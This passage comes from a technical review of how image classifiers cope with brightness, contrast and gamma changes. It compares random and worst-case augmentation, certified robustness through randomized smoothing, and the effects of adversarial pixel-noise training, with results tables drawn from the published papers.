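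The usual ImageNet preprocessing does not have these effects, because it subtracts and divides by constants calculated once for the whole dataset, so a dark photograph stays dark. Standardizing each photograph separately discards its overall brightness, and also its overall color cast if each color channel is standardized separately. Both can help identify what a photograph shows.

Taking logarithms causes two problems in dark images. The logarithm of a black pixel is minus infinity, so software has to add a small constant first, and this offset prevents exact cancellation. Logarithms also amplify noise in the darkest parts of night photographs, because going from level 2 to level 3 in an 8-bit image changes the logarithm about 80 times as much as going from level 200 to 201.

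Histogram equalization, which spreads pixel values evenly over the available range, depends almost entirely on their order. It therefore cancels gain, offset and gamma together, provided that clipping or rounding has not made different pixels equal. Equalization is one of the edits in AugMix, which suggests a way for AugMix to help with changes it leaves out. Let E(x) be the equalized version of x, and let T be a brightness, contrast or gamma change that preserves the order of the pixels. If a classifier f always gives the same prediction for an image and its equalized version, then

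$$f(T(x)) = f(E(T(x))) = f(E(x)) = f(x)$$

and T cannot alter the prediction. AugMix only encourages this property, and only on its training photographs. It also usually blends the equalized image with others. The first step in the equation requires consistent predictions on the darkened or faded image itself, and a model may not have learned that if few of its training photographs look similar.

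### Unlimited data and a perfect classifier

In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021), Calian, Stimberg and colleagues studied what random and worst-case augmentation would achieve with unlimited training data. Their method, AdversarialAugment, alters photographs by passing them through an image-processing neural network, and searches for changes to that network's weights that raise the classifier's loss. They compare it with DeepAugment, which distorts such networks at random. The same reasoning applies to photometric settings, with s in place of the network weights.

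Let α be the unknown distribution of settings that the classifier will meet in use, and β the distribution that training draws from or searches over. For a problem with two classes, Calian and colleagues assume the following:

1. Some classifier within the model's reach labels every unaltered photograph correctly.
2. Any group of settings that has a positive probability under α also has a positive probability under β.
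3. No setting that training can use changes the correct label, and the perfect classifier also labels the altered photographs correctly.

They call the second and third conditions together corruption coverage. If photographs in use have gamma values between 0.7 and 1.5, drawing training values uniformly between 0.5 and 2 satisfies the second condition, but drawing them between 0.5 and 1.2 does not.

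Under these assumptions, the perfect classifier makes no mistakes at any training setting, so its average and worst-case losses are both zero. Calian and colleagues show that the errors of random and worst-case training both approach zero as the number of training examples grows. If the average error over β is zero, mistakes can occur only at settings with zero probability under β, and coverage means that these settings also have zero probability under α.

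The result requires only that β can produce a setting, however rarely. A combination with a probability of one in a million counts as covered, but a model would almost certainly never see it for a given photograph in 90 epochs. Random training can therefore fail in practice even when every setting is covered.

With limited data, how often each setting comes up matters. Let R_α and R_β be a classifier's average error under the two distributions, and let C be the largest ratio between the probability of any group of settings under α and its probability under β. Then

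$$R_\alpha \leq C \cdot R_\beta$$

If the gamma values of all photographs in use fall within one tenth of a uniform training range, C is 10, and the error in use could be 20% even if the average training error is 2%. If three settings each stay within one tenth of their ranges, C is 1,000. The classifier could then mislabel every photograph in use with an average error of 0.1% over the training distribution.

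Worst-case error needs no such correction, because a classifier that mislabels 15% of photographs when each gets the most harmful setting in the covered range cannot mislabel more than 15% under any α within that range. Calian and colleagues conclude that worst-case training minimizes an upper bound on the expected loss in use, whereas random training minimizes only a proxy. The quality of the proxy depends on the same ratio of probabilities.

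A model with a lower worst-case error can have a higher average error. Suppose one model mislabels 10% of photographs at ordinary settings and 60% at an extreme one, while a second mislabels 20% at every setting. A worst-case objective favors the second model. If 5% of the photographs in use have the extreme setting, the first model's average error is 12.5% and the second's is 20%. The second model has the lower average error only if more than a fifth of the photographs have the extreme setting. The two measures don't conflict if a perfect classifier is available and there is enough data to find it, because that classifier is best on both.

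Calian and colleagues also consider what happens when coverage is incomplete. Let q be the share of photographs so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change could alter the correct label, and r the share of changes in use that training doesn't cover. With unlimited data, a model trained by their idealized method makes no mistakes outside these two groups. Even if it mislabels everything within them, its error cannot exceed

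$$q + r$$

If 2% of photographs are near the boundary and 5% of those in use are darker than training allowed, the limit is 7%. Widening the training range lowers the second percentage but can raise the first. For example, a gamma of 10 changes a pixel value of 0.5 to about 0.001, which an 8-bit image stores as 0. At that setting, many photographs would be almost entirely black.

A range that is too wide harms worst-case training more than random training. If some settings turn every image black and there are 1,000 equally common categories, the lowest average loss a model can achieve on the black images is ln 1000, or about 6.9. Recognizable photographs usually have a much lower loss, so the search would keep choosing the black version and the model would learn almost nothing about the object. If those settings make up a tenth of the range, random draws waste only a tenth of their training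 images. The argument for worst-case training therefore depends on limits that keep the object recognizable.

Calian and colleagues' own system covered brightness poorly. They took 640 images from CIFAR-10-C and tried to reproduce each corruption by adjusting two of their image-processing networks. Both networks came close on most of the 15 corruptions but did poorly on brightness and snow. Fifty steps of adjustment may have been too few to find the best match, so this doesn't prove that the networks cannot produce the brightness change. Still, it makes experiments with AdversarialAugment a weak test of worst-case brightness training. A direct search over the brightness setting covers the change by design, within the chosen range.

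The consistency result also provides no guarantee for the published AugMix, whose training does not cover changes in brightness and contrast. Its gains on these must come from generalization, perhaps through equalization.

### Guarantees for every setting in a range

A search for harmful settings can miss some and so overstate robust accuracy. A certificate avoids this by proving that a model's prediction stays the same for every setting in a range. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a certificate covering the required range. This share is a lower limit on robust accuracy. For common types of neural network, checking every possible input exactly is NP-complete, so the computing time can become impractical for large models.

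Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by changing the classifier. It makes many randomly altered copies of a photograph, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the method works with any classifier because it uses only the predictions. Researchers first developed it for pixel noise. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended it to transformations with adjustable settings.

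Additive brightness shows how it works. Suppose the random offsets come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and the ordinary classifier labels 90% of the copies correctly. If the photograph is now 0.2 brighter than before, the offsets are in effect centered on 0.2. The two sets of copies overlap a great deal, so the share of correct answers can fall only so far. In the least favorable case, all the mistakes are at the bright end, and after a shift of b the share of correct answers is

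$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \frac{b}{0.3}\right)$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The share stays above one half for any b below 0.3·Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 0.38. The same reasoning applies to darkening. The majority answer therefore cannot change for any offset between −0.38 and 0.38, and the software doesn't need to test those offsets one by one.

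The proof requires two changes in a row to equal a single change of the same kind. Offsets meet this condition because they add up, as long as nothing clips. Gamma values multiply instead:

$$(x^{\gamma})^{\beta} = x^{\gamma\beta}$$

Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, used this property to produce the first certificates for gamma changes. They draw random gamma values from a Rayleigh distribution, which gives only positive numbers, and scale it so that half of the values fall below 1. If the ordinary classifier labels at least a share p of the copies correctly, with p above one half, the majority answer is safe for every gamma value between

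$$\gamma_1 = \sqrt{\log_2 \frac{1}{p}} \quad \text{and} \quad \gamma_2 = \sqrt{\log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}}$$

For p = 0.6 the range is 0.86 to 1.15, and for p = 0.9 it is 0.39 to 1.82. The software can test only a finite number of copies, so it uses a statistical lower limit for p. Muravev and Petiushko accept a 0.1% risk that this limit is too high.

On ImageNet, their smoothed ResNet-50 correctly labeled 63% of the test images with a certificate for all gamma values from 0.1 to 2.68. This is the widest range that their 1,000 random copies can certify, and it requires all 1,000 to receive the correct label. The lower limit for p is then about 0.993, from which the formulas give this range. The range is very wide for a photograph. A gamma of 0.1 turns a nearly black pixel of 0.01 into 0.63, and a gamma of 2.68 turns a middle gray of 0.5 into 0.16.

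In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) developed a method that also handles combinations of changes. They tested it with a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images and compared it with three earlier methods, including TSS and GSmooth.

| Change | Certified range | Korzh and colleagues | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% | TSS 68%, GSmooth 67% |
| Contrast | 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% | Muravev and Petiushko 68%, GSmooth 67% |
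| Gamma, brightening | 0.5 to 1 | 66% | Muravev and Petiushko 61% |
| Gamma, darkening | 1 to 2 | 66% | Muravev and Petiushko 54% |
| Contrast with brightness | 0.6 to 1.4 and −0.4 to 0.4 | 62% | GSmooth 62%, TSS 59% |
| Gamma with contrast | 0.8 to 1.4 and 0.6 to 2 | 62% | no result |

With 500 images, the margin of error on each percentage is about 4 points, so most of the differences between methods are too small to be informative. The 12-point difference for darkening is larger but hard to interpret. Muravev and Petiushko's 63% applies to a range that includes all gamma values from 1 to 2, so their accuracy on the narrower range must have been at least 63% in their own test. The 54% may therefore reflect differences in training or test images more than a weakness of the method.

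None of these certificates depends on worst-case training. Korzh and colleagues fine-tuned their models for two epochs on randomly altered images, with an added penalty for inconsistent predictions. After this training, about two thirds of the predictions were both correct and provably stable over moderate gamma ranges. The ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's study labeled 76% of unaltered photographs correctly. If 76% is roughly the ceiling for this type of network, better training could add at most about 10 percentage points to worst-case accuracy over these gamma ranges, and about 14 points when contrast and brightness vary together.

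The share of images that can be certified falls much further when a geometric change is added to the photometric one. Korzh and colleagues certified only 9% of the images for contrast between 0.8 and 1.2 combined with shifts of up to 25 pixels. They explain that the random copies often vary so much that the correct label gets less than half the votes, and their method then can't issue a certificate. The model could still be right on more than 9% of the images, since a missing certificate doesn't show that it made a mistake.

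The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the ordinary network inside it alone to save computation loses the guarantee. In Korzh and colleagues' tests, each certified prediction needed 1,000 evaluations of that network. Certifying 500 images for gamma took 1,450 seconds, almost 3 seconds per image.

Smoothing may add little to actual robustness. Muravev and Petiushko also tested their models directly by changing gamma in small steps until the first mistake. The smoothed classifier and an ordinary one trained with the same random augmentation performed almost equally well, and the smoothed one did better than its certificates guaranteed. In this test, the robustness came from the random augmentation, and smoothing made it possible to prove part of it.

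Rounding weakens the guarantees considerably. A gamma of 2 rounds some dark pixels to 0, and a later gamma of 0.5 can't restore them, so two changes in a row no longer equal a single one. Fischer and colleagues point out that this matters because a system in use receives only the altered photograph. A certificate around the altered version may not cover the original if no permitted change turns the altered version back into it.

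To allow for rounding, Muravev and Petiushko add a second layer of smoothing with pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 81% for gamma between 0.154 and 2.44 when they ignored rounding. With 8-bit images, it fell to between 13% and 33%, depending on the range and the accepted risk of error, even though the ranges were much narrower (0.71 to 1.33 and 0.86 to 1.15). The second layer also requires more computation, since taking 50 noise samples for each of 40 gamma values means 2,000 evaluations per photograph. Even if all 40 gamma values lead to the correct label, the certified range is only about 0.5 to 1.6 before any allowance for rounding. The low accuracy figures are therefore partly due to the small number of samples, and they don't show that the model mislabels the remaining images.

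Clipping raises the same problem for brightness and contrast. The ImageNet percentages above apply to idealized changes, so they are not guarantees for overexposed photographs.

Certification research in 2025 and 2026 has also dealt with other kinds of change. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) is about camera motion, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) is about faster certificates against pixel noise. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) comes closer to photometric robustness. It applies an automatic proof tool to driving controllers, on images at 80% to 120% and 60% to 140% of their original brightness. Each check took less than a second. The NvidiaNet network failed one of the safety requirements in both ranges, while a ResNet18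 generally did better. The requirements concern driving commands rather than object labels, so the results can't be compared with the ImageNet percentages.

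## Experiments with adversarial pixel noise: effects on contrast, fog and brightness

Pixel-noise adversarial training, the most widely studied form of worst-case training, mostly failed to protect classifiers against photometric changes in experiments published between 2019 and 2021. Networks trained this way made many more mistakes on low-contrast and foggy images, and they did no better on brightened ones.

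### Accuracy on the three corruptions

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared two wide residual networks on CIFAR-10-C, one trained normally and the other trained against pixel noise under an L-infinity limit of 8/255. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports a similar comparison on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 and a deeper ResNet-152 with an added denoising layer. Other research groups had trained both networks under L-infinity limits. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities.

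| Network and test | Training | Unaltered images | Brightness | Contrast | Fog | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | 95 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 76.3 |
| | Pixel noise | 87.3 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 72.7 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | Ordinary | 75.2 | 68.0 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 39.2 |
| | Pixel noise | 60.5 | 51.1 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet-C | Ordinary | – | 71.2 | 42.8 | 49.1 | 45.0 |
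| | Pixel noise | – | 58.8 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 35.0 |

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports the 87.3%, apparently for the same noise-trained network. It shows that part of each loss is unrelated to the corruption, because noise training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. That drop accounts for nearly all of the loss on brightness. The CIFAR-10 network lost about 7 points on brightened images and 8 on unaltered ones, and the ResNet-50 lost 17 and 15.

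Noise training reduces accuracy much more on contrast and fog. The ResNet-50 lost 31 points on contrast and 40 on fog, which left its accuracy below 10% on both. On CIFAR-10-C, the gap between the network with ordinary training and the one with noise training widens with severity. At the mildest contrast setting, their accuracies were 95% and 87%, about the same gap as on unaltered images. At the strongest setting, they were 86% and 55%.

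Training against adversarial noise can lower accuracy on contrast and fog even when average accuracy across corruptions improves. An AlexNet trained against universal noise, a single harmful pattern added to every image, improved from 21% to 22% on average across ImageNet-C. But its accuracy fell from 15% to 5% on contrast and from 18% to 4% on fog.

Training on random noise has a similar effect, so the worst-case search is not the cause. When Ford and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network on random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, its contrast accuracy was 59%, compared with 77% for the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, training an Inception v3 network on random noise lowered its accuracy from 45% to 39% on contrast and from 60% to 54% on fog, while its accuracy on brightness stayed at 69%.

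Ford and colleagues generated the corruptions for those ImageNet results themselves. On ImageNet-C's released JPEG files, the contrast scores were 35.9% with ordinary training and 35.8% with noise training, so there was almost no loss. This is probably because noise training also helps with compression damage, which offsets the harm. The file format also affects absolute scores. At the fourth contrast severity, the ordinary network scored 31% on freshly generated images and 16% on the JPEGs.

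### The frequency explanation

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies are broad patterns that change slowly across the picture, such as a sky that darkens toward one side, while high spatial frequencies are fine patterns that change from pixel to pixel. Yin and colleagues argue that fog and contrast mainly alter low frequencies, and that noise training makes a network ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones.

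For contrast, the first part of the argument follows from the formula. If no pixel clips, a contrast change by a factor c about the mean m alters the photograph x by

$$C(x) - x = -(1-c)(x - m)$$

This is a weakened negative of the photograph itself. To measure how much of a corruption lies in high frequencies, Yin and colleagues apply a filter H that keeps only those frequencies, and divide the energy that remains by the total. For contrast, the factor 1 − c cancels:

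$$\frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|^2}{\|C(x)-x\|^2} = \frac{\|H(x-m)\|^2}{\|x-m\|^2}$$

The share of a contrast change's energy at low frequencies is the same at every severity, and equals the share in the photograph with its mean removed. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so contrast changes do too. Additive brightness is a more extreme case, because a constant has the lowest possible frequency. Random pixel noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies.

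Yin and colleagues tested the second part of the argument by adding one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, always at the same strength. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on random or adversarial noise did far better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the lowest. The researchers also tested random noise restricted to a narrow low-frequency band, where the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the noise-trained networks.

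These tests show what the networks are sensitive to, but not that relying on low frequencies causes the losses on fog and contrast. A more direct test was to train networks with a filter applied to their input. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and forces the network to use low frequencies, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-50 networks on freshly generated ImageNet corruptions.

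| Training | Unaltered images | Brightness | Contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76 | 70 | 44 | 57 |
| Low-pass filter | 71 | 62 | 35 | 40 |
| High-pass filter | 75 | 69 | 49 | 65 |
| Random Gaussian noise | 74 | 67 | 36 | 47 |
| AutoAugment | 77 | 74 | 57 | 65 |

The low-pass filter alone lowered accuracy on contrast about as much as noise training did, and lowered it even more on fog. The high-pass filter raised accuracy on both, which is good evidence for the frequency explanation. It did not help with brightness, although such a filter removes an image's average level and should cancel an additive shift, possibly because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption involves clipping. On CIFAR-10-C the high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, including contrast and fog, so the benefit depends on the dataset or the filter.

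AutoAugment, in the last row, is an earlier set of random edits tuned for clean accuracy, and AugMix uses the same operations. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast edits from AutoAugment, but accuracy still rose by 12 points on contrast and 4 on brightness. Evidently, varied random edits can help with photometric changes that are not among them.

Frequency alone does not predict which training will help. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average strength as the fog corruption at each frequency, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy on fog fell from 96% to 91% at the mildest severity and from 74% to 46% at the strongest. Unlike the added noise, the fog corruption also reduces the photograph's contrast. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari,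 Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, training method and architecture, so the pattern on CIFAR-10 may not hold for every modern classifier.

Recognizing low-contrast images also conflicts with the goal of noise training. At ImageNet-C's strongest contrast setting, every pixel of a photograph with a mean of 0.5 lies within 0.025 of middle gray, which is less than 8/255 (about 0.031). If a network's predictions never changed under noise of up to 8/255, it would have to give all such photographs the same label as a plain gray image. Real noise-trained networks are not that consistent, and they learn to resist noise around ordinary photographs rather than faded ones. Still, training a network to ignore small pixel differences could plausibly make it worse at recognizing objects in low-contrast images, where only small differences remain.

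### Smaller noise limits

These comparisons used existing noise-trained networks, whose noise limits nobody had tuned for corruptions. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested whether a better limit would change the result by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many different limits. Under L-infinity, a limit of 8/255 gave an average accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly below ordinary training, while 1/255 gave 83%.

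An L2 limit, which caps the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, did slightly better still and worked best at 0.1. The table shows percent accuracy at different L2 limits.

| L2 limit | Brightness | Contrast | Fog | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 93.3 | 76.4 | 88.5 | 74.6 |
| 0.01 | 93.2 | 72.3 | 86.7 | 78.2 |
| 0.1 | 92.0 | 63.5 | 77.5 | 83.4 |
| 0.5 | 85.4 | 50.5 | 61.5 | 79.4 |
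| 1 | 79.0 | 44.0 | 54.1 | 73.7 |

Tuning the limit therefore fixes the low average, but not the losses on contrast and fog. Accuracy on both fell each of the eight times Kireev and colleagues raised the limit. At a limit of 0.01, noise spread evenly over the image would change each value by less than a twentieth of one 8-bit level, yet contrast accuracy is already 4 points lower. At a limit that small, the loss can't be explained by faded images lying within the limit of plain gray. At a limit of 0.1, brightness accuracy again falls about as much as accuracy on unaltered images, which drops from 95.1% to 93.6%.

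The paper says that, compared with ordinary training, L2 adversarial training helps with each corruption type in CIFAR-10-C, but also that every method tested does worse on fog and contrast. Both statements can be true because "type" means one of the benchmark's four groups, and a group's average can rise while accuracy on one of its members falls. Averaging the published results by ImageNet-C's groups shows that accuracy rises from 53% to 82% for noise, from 75% to 83% for blur and from 79% to 83% for digital corruptions, which include contrast. Accuracy falls from 86.3% to 85.8% for weather, which includes fog and brightness, so with this grouping the first statement holds for three of the four types.

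The benefit is much smaller on larger images. Kireev and colleagues also trained on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's categories. Average accuracy on the corruptions rose only from 47.5% to 48.4% with the best L2 limit, while AugMix with its consistency term reached 59.3%. The paper gives no separate ImageNet-100 results for fog, contrast or brightness, so the details above apply only to 32-by-32-pixel images.

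Some variants of noise training do less harm. AdvProp trains on both clean and adversarial images and keeps separate normalization statistics for each. On CIFAR-10-C, it scored 88.2% on fog, almost the same as ordinary training, but 68.6% on contrast, which was 8 points lower than ordinary training.

The losses seem to depend more on the kind of change than on its size. The contrast corruption moves a CIFAR-10 image by an average L2 distance of 2.8 at the mildest severity and 9.5 at the strongest, which are 28 and 95 times the best training limit. But the Gaussian noise corruption is also far outside the limit, with distances from 2.2 to 5.3, and accuracy under it rose from 47% to 83%.

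### Gamma changes and newer models

Photometric changes also affect how well noise training works. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, made versions of CIFAR-10 with gamma values of 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4. For each version, they trained one wide residual network normally and another against L-infinity noise of up to 8/255, then tested both on images with the same gamma value. Across the versions, clean accuracy stayed almost constant with ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely with noise training.

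This experiment shows that a fixed noise limit can be easier or harder to withstand depending on the exposure of the images. A gamma of 1.4 shrinks small differences between pixel values near 0.1 to about 56% of their size and enlarges small differences near 0.9 by about a third, while the permitted noise stays the same. The experiment does not show whether a noise-trained network can handle an unexpected gamma change, because the gamma value was the same in training and testing.

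In a related experiment, Ding and colleagues pushed pixel values toward 0 or 1, which they call saturation, though it is closer to a change in contrast than in color. At a strong setting that turns a pixel of 0.6 into 0.91, robust accuracy rose from 43% to 80%. At a setting that instead pulls the same pixel to 0.52, it fell to 33%. Robust accuracy tended to be higher when images of different classes were farther apart, but distance is only part of the explanation, because Ding and colleagues also found datasets with equal distances and different robustness.

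*Robust Local Features for Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2019) examines photometric changes more directly, by measuring how steeply the loss of noise-trained networks changes with brightness and gamma. The loss changed less steeply with a training method that emphasizes local image features than with two standard forms of adversarial training. This is encouraging, but it does not show that a network labels strongly darkened images correctly.

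All of these results come from networks that are small or old by current standards. No published test appears to give separate fog and contrast scores for a large recent model trained against adversarial pixel noise. The closest recent evidence is *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), which studies ViT-B/16, a transformer. Despite the title, the training images had preset Gaussian blur or noise instead of worst-case perturbations. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the same family of corruptions but did not affect accuracy on other families, and accuracy on clean images barely changed.

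Worst-case training thus seems to help mainly against changes that resemble those it searches over. For pixel noise, similar changes include blur and JPEG compression on small images, which also affect fine detail, but not changes that rescale pixel values across the whole photograph. A developer who wants protection against contrast or gamma changes has to include them in the search.

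## Experiments that train directly on brightness, contrast and gamma changes

Sehwag and colleagues and Hsiung and colleagues both trained ImageNet classifiers on photometric changes, then tested them at the most harmful settings a search could find. Sehwag's group recommends training on random settings because searching for harmful ones brought no clear benefit, while Hsiung's group calls the search essential to training. Neither paper compares the two kinds of training on ImageNet with everything else held equal, and much of the disagreement may come from the papers' use of different photometric changes, ranges and networks.

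### Random training under a worst-of-50 test

Sehwag and colleagues studied 24 image changes in five groups: eight geometric changes, six kinds of noise, five of blur, three of weather, and two photometric changes, brightness and gamma. They tested each change separately with a worst-of-50 search. Their ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet without augmentation, labeled 68.4% of unaltered photographs correctly, but its accuracy averaged 21.4% over the 24 attacks.

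How much of this damage comes from brightness and gamma is harder to establish, because the paper's ImageNet figures appear to be swapped with those for R-ImageNet, a 10-class subset. The table keeps the paper's labels and gives each group's accuracy in percent. The last row is an average weighted by the number of changes in each group.

| Group | Changes | Labeled "ImageNet" | Labeled "R-ImageNet" |
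|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 8 | 37.2 | 21.0 |
| Noise | 6 | 29.7 | 14.6 |
| Blur | 5 | 46.7 | 28.8 |
| Photometric | 2 | 18.6 | 33.7 |
| Weather | 3 | 21.3 | 15.7 |
| Weighted average | 24 | 33.8 | 21.4 |

Elsewhere, the paper reports overall accuracies of 21.4% for ImageNet and 33.2% for R-ImageNet, which fit only if the columns are swapped. The photometric baseline on ImageNet is therefore almost certainly 33.7%. The 10-class network did worse, at 18.6%, perhaps because it had far fewer training photographs to learn about lighting from.

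Sehwag and colleagues then trained new networks on randomly altered photographs, using one random setting per photograph at each training step. The next table shows how changes to training affected accuracy under photometric attack on ImageNet. The values come from adding the reported gains and losses to the 33.7% baseline, and each is an average across the brightness and gamma attacks.

| Changes used in training | Accuracy under photometric attack |
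|---|---|
| None | 33.7% |
| The photometric change used in the attack | 60.5% |
| The other photometric change | about 54% |
| All 24 changes | 55.8% |
| A geometric change | about 32% |
| A weather change | about 31% |
| A kind of noise | about 30% |
| A kind of blur | about 28% |

Random training on the same change used in the test raised accuracy by 26.8 points, to within 8 points of the baseline network's clean accuracy. Worst-case training could add little more than those 8 points unless it also improved clean accuracy.

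A network trained on only one of the two photometric changes got about three quarters of the gain when tested on the other. This suggests that a model doesn't learn to handle only the formula it trained on, at least when the two changes are this similar. Training on other groups lowered photometric robustness by 2 to 6 points, and photometric training had almost no effect on robustness to the other groups, including weather.

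The network trained on all 24 changes got more than four fifths of the gain, even though only about one in twelve of its training images had a brightness or gamma change. If so few random examples are enough, concentrating training on the most harmful settings may not add much.

The gains would probably be smaller over a stronger baseline. ImageNet training normally includes random crops and mirroring, and a ResNet-50 trained that way labels about 76% of unaltered photographs correctly. Training on all 24 changes raised clean accuracy from 68.4% to 71.8%, so some of the benefit may come from using any augmentation at all.

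### Worst-of-10 training and its cost

None of those ImageNet networks was trained with a search. Sehwag and colleagues compared random training with worst-of-10 training only on R-ImageNet, using the smaller ResNet-18. Over 100 epochs, the two methods reached similar clean accuracy and similar accuracy under a worst-of-50 attack, but random training took a sixth of the time.

This is the most direct evidence that searching is unnecessary, but the paper does not name the change used in this comparison, so it may have been a rotation or a blur rather than brightness or gamma. The paper also gives the results as two closely matching curves without numbers, which could hide a difference of a few points. That difference would matter because a search could add at most about 8 points on ImageNet.

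The sixfold cost is roughly what one would expect. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, an ordinary training step takes three units of time and a worst-of-k step takes k + 2. The ratio is

$$\frac{k+2}{3}$$

which gives 4 for worst-of-10 and about 17 for worst-of-50. The measured factor is higher than 4, probably because the computer also has to produce ten altered copies of each photograph.

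### Gradient search over several changes

Hsiung and colleagues' method, generalized adversarial training, applies six changes in sequence to each training photograph: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and pixel noise. The contrast change is a gain, meaning that it multiplies pixel values. At each stage, a gradient search finds a harmful setting, and the next stage starts from the altered photograph. On ImageNet, the order is random for each batch.

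Brightness can shift by up to 0.2 in either direction, and gain and saturation can each range from 0.7 to 1.3. Rotation can reach 10 degrees either way, and hue can take any value. The noise limit on ImageNet is 4/255. For brightness, the search takes seven steps of about 0.07 each, which together cover 0.5. The full range is 0.4 wide, so the search can reach either end from any starting point.

Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from a network already trained against pixel noise. Training the ImageNet model then took about three days on 64 V100 graphics processors, or some 4,600 processor-hours. This includes the search for harmful noise and rotations, so searching over photometric settings alone would take less computation.

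The table gives accuracy in percent for three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Each middle column shows accuracy under one change at its most harmful setting, and the last column combines all the changes except noise.

| Training | Unaltered | Saturation | Brightness | Gain | Five changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 21.1 |
| Pixel noise only | 62.4 | 58.4 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 9.0 |
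| Hsiung and colleagues | 60.0 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 38.9 |

Their network loses only about 2 points of accuracy at the worst brightness or gain setting, while the ordinary network loses 7 for brightness and 4 for gain. But the ordinary network starts out much more accurate, so it is still 11.5 points better under the worst brightness and 13.7 points better under the worst gain. Ordinary training is therefore the better choice for handling either change alone at these strengths.

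Noise training causes most of the loss in accuracy on unaltered photographs. The network trained only against noise is 13.7 points less accurate on them than the ordinary network, and the full method loses another 2.4 points. Compared with noise training alone, the full method adds 4.1 points under the worst brightness and 2.2 under the worst gain. This comparison is a better guide to the effect of photometric training, but training on hue and rotation changes also contributed to the improvements.

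Combining photometric training with noise does not always reduce robustness this much. When Sehwag and colleagues added pixel noise to their mixture of 24 random changes, robustness to those changes fell by only 1 to 5 points. They do not report that network's clean accuracy.

The results on smaller images are similar. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary wide residual network scored 89.1% under the worst brightness and 91.3% under the worst gain, compared with 81.7% and 81.0% after generalized adversarial training with a random order of changes. The gap between the two methods was smallest on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. There, a version of the adversarial training that also searched for the most harmful order scored 92.5% under the worst brightness, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary network, but scored 1.4 points lower than the ordinary network under the worst gain.

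The method has a clear advantage only when several changes act together. Hue, saturation and rotation changes together lower the ordinary network's accuracy to 33.4%, and adding brightness and gain changes lowers it to 21.1%, a further loss of more than a third. The same addition lowers the accuracy of the network trained on all these changes from 44.5% to 38.9%, a loss of about an eighth. But photographs with arbitrary hues are rare outside image-editing software, and the paper has no test that combines only brightness and gain.

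Accuracy under the combined attack also depends on how thorough the search is. In *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) kept the same overall ranges but let a sequence repeat a change, with a smaller range each time. In one ImageNet example, applying saturation and rotation twice raised the share of successful attacks from 23.8% to 35.5%. The 38.9% figure is therefore probably too optimistic. Sun and colleagues studied only attacks, not training for robustness.

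### The ablation in favor of searching

To test whether their search was necessary, Hsiung and colleagues instead altered CIFAR-10 training images with random settings, then trained networks on them while searching only for harmful pixel noise. The table gives accuracy in percent for wide residual networks. The attack combines all five changes other than noise and also searches for the most harmful order in which to apply them.

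| Training | Starting network | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings, fixed in advance | Ordinary | 88.1 | 28.5 |
| Random settings, fixed in advance | Trained against noise | 85.4 | 47.5 |
| Gradient search | Trained against noise | 83.4 | 67.8 |

The paper reports that searching gives an advantage of up to 54 points, but this is over a control trained from scratch. When the starting networks are similar, the advantage is about 20 points. The choice of starting network makes a difference of 19 points between the two controls, nearly as much as searching does.

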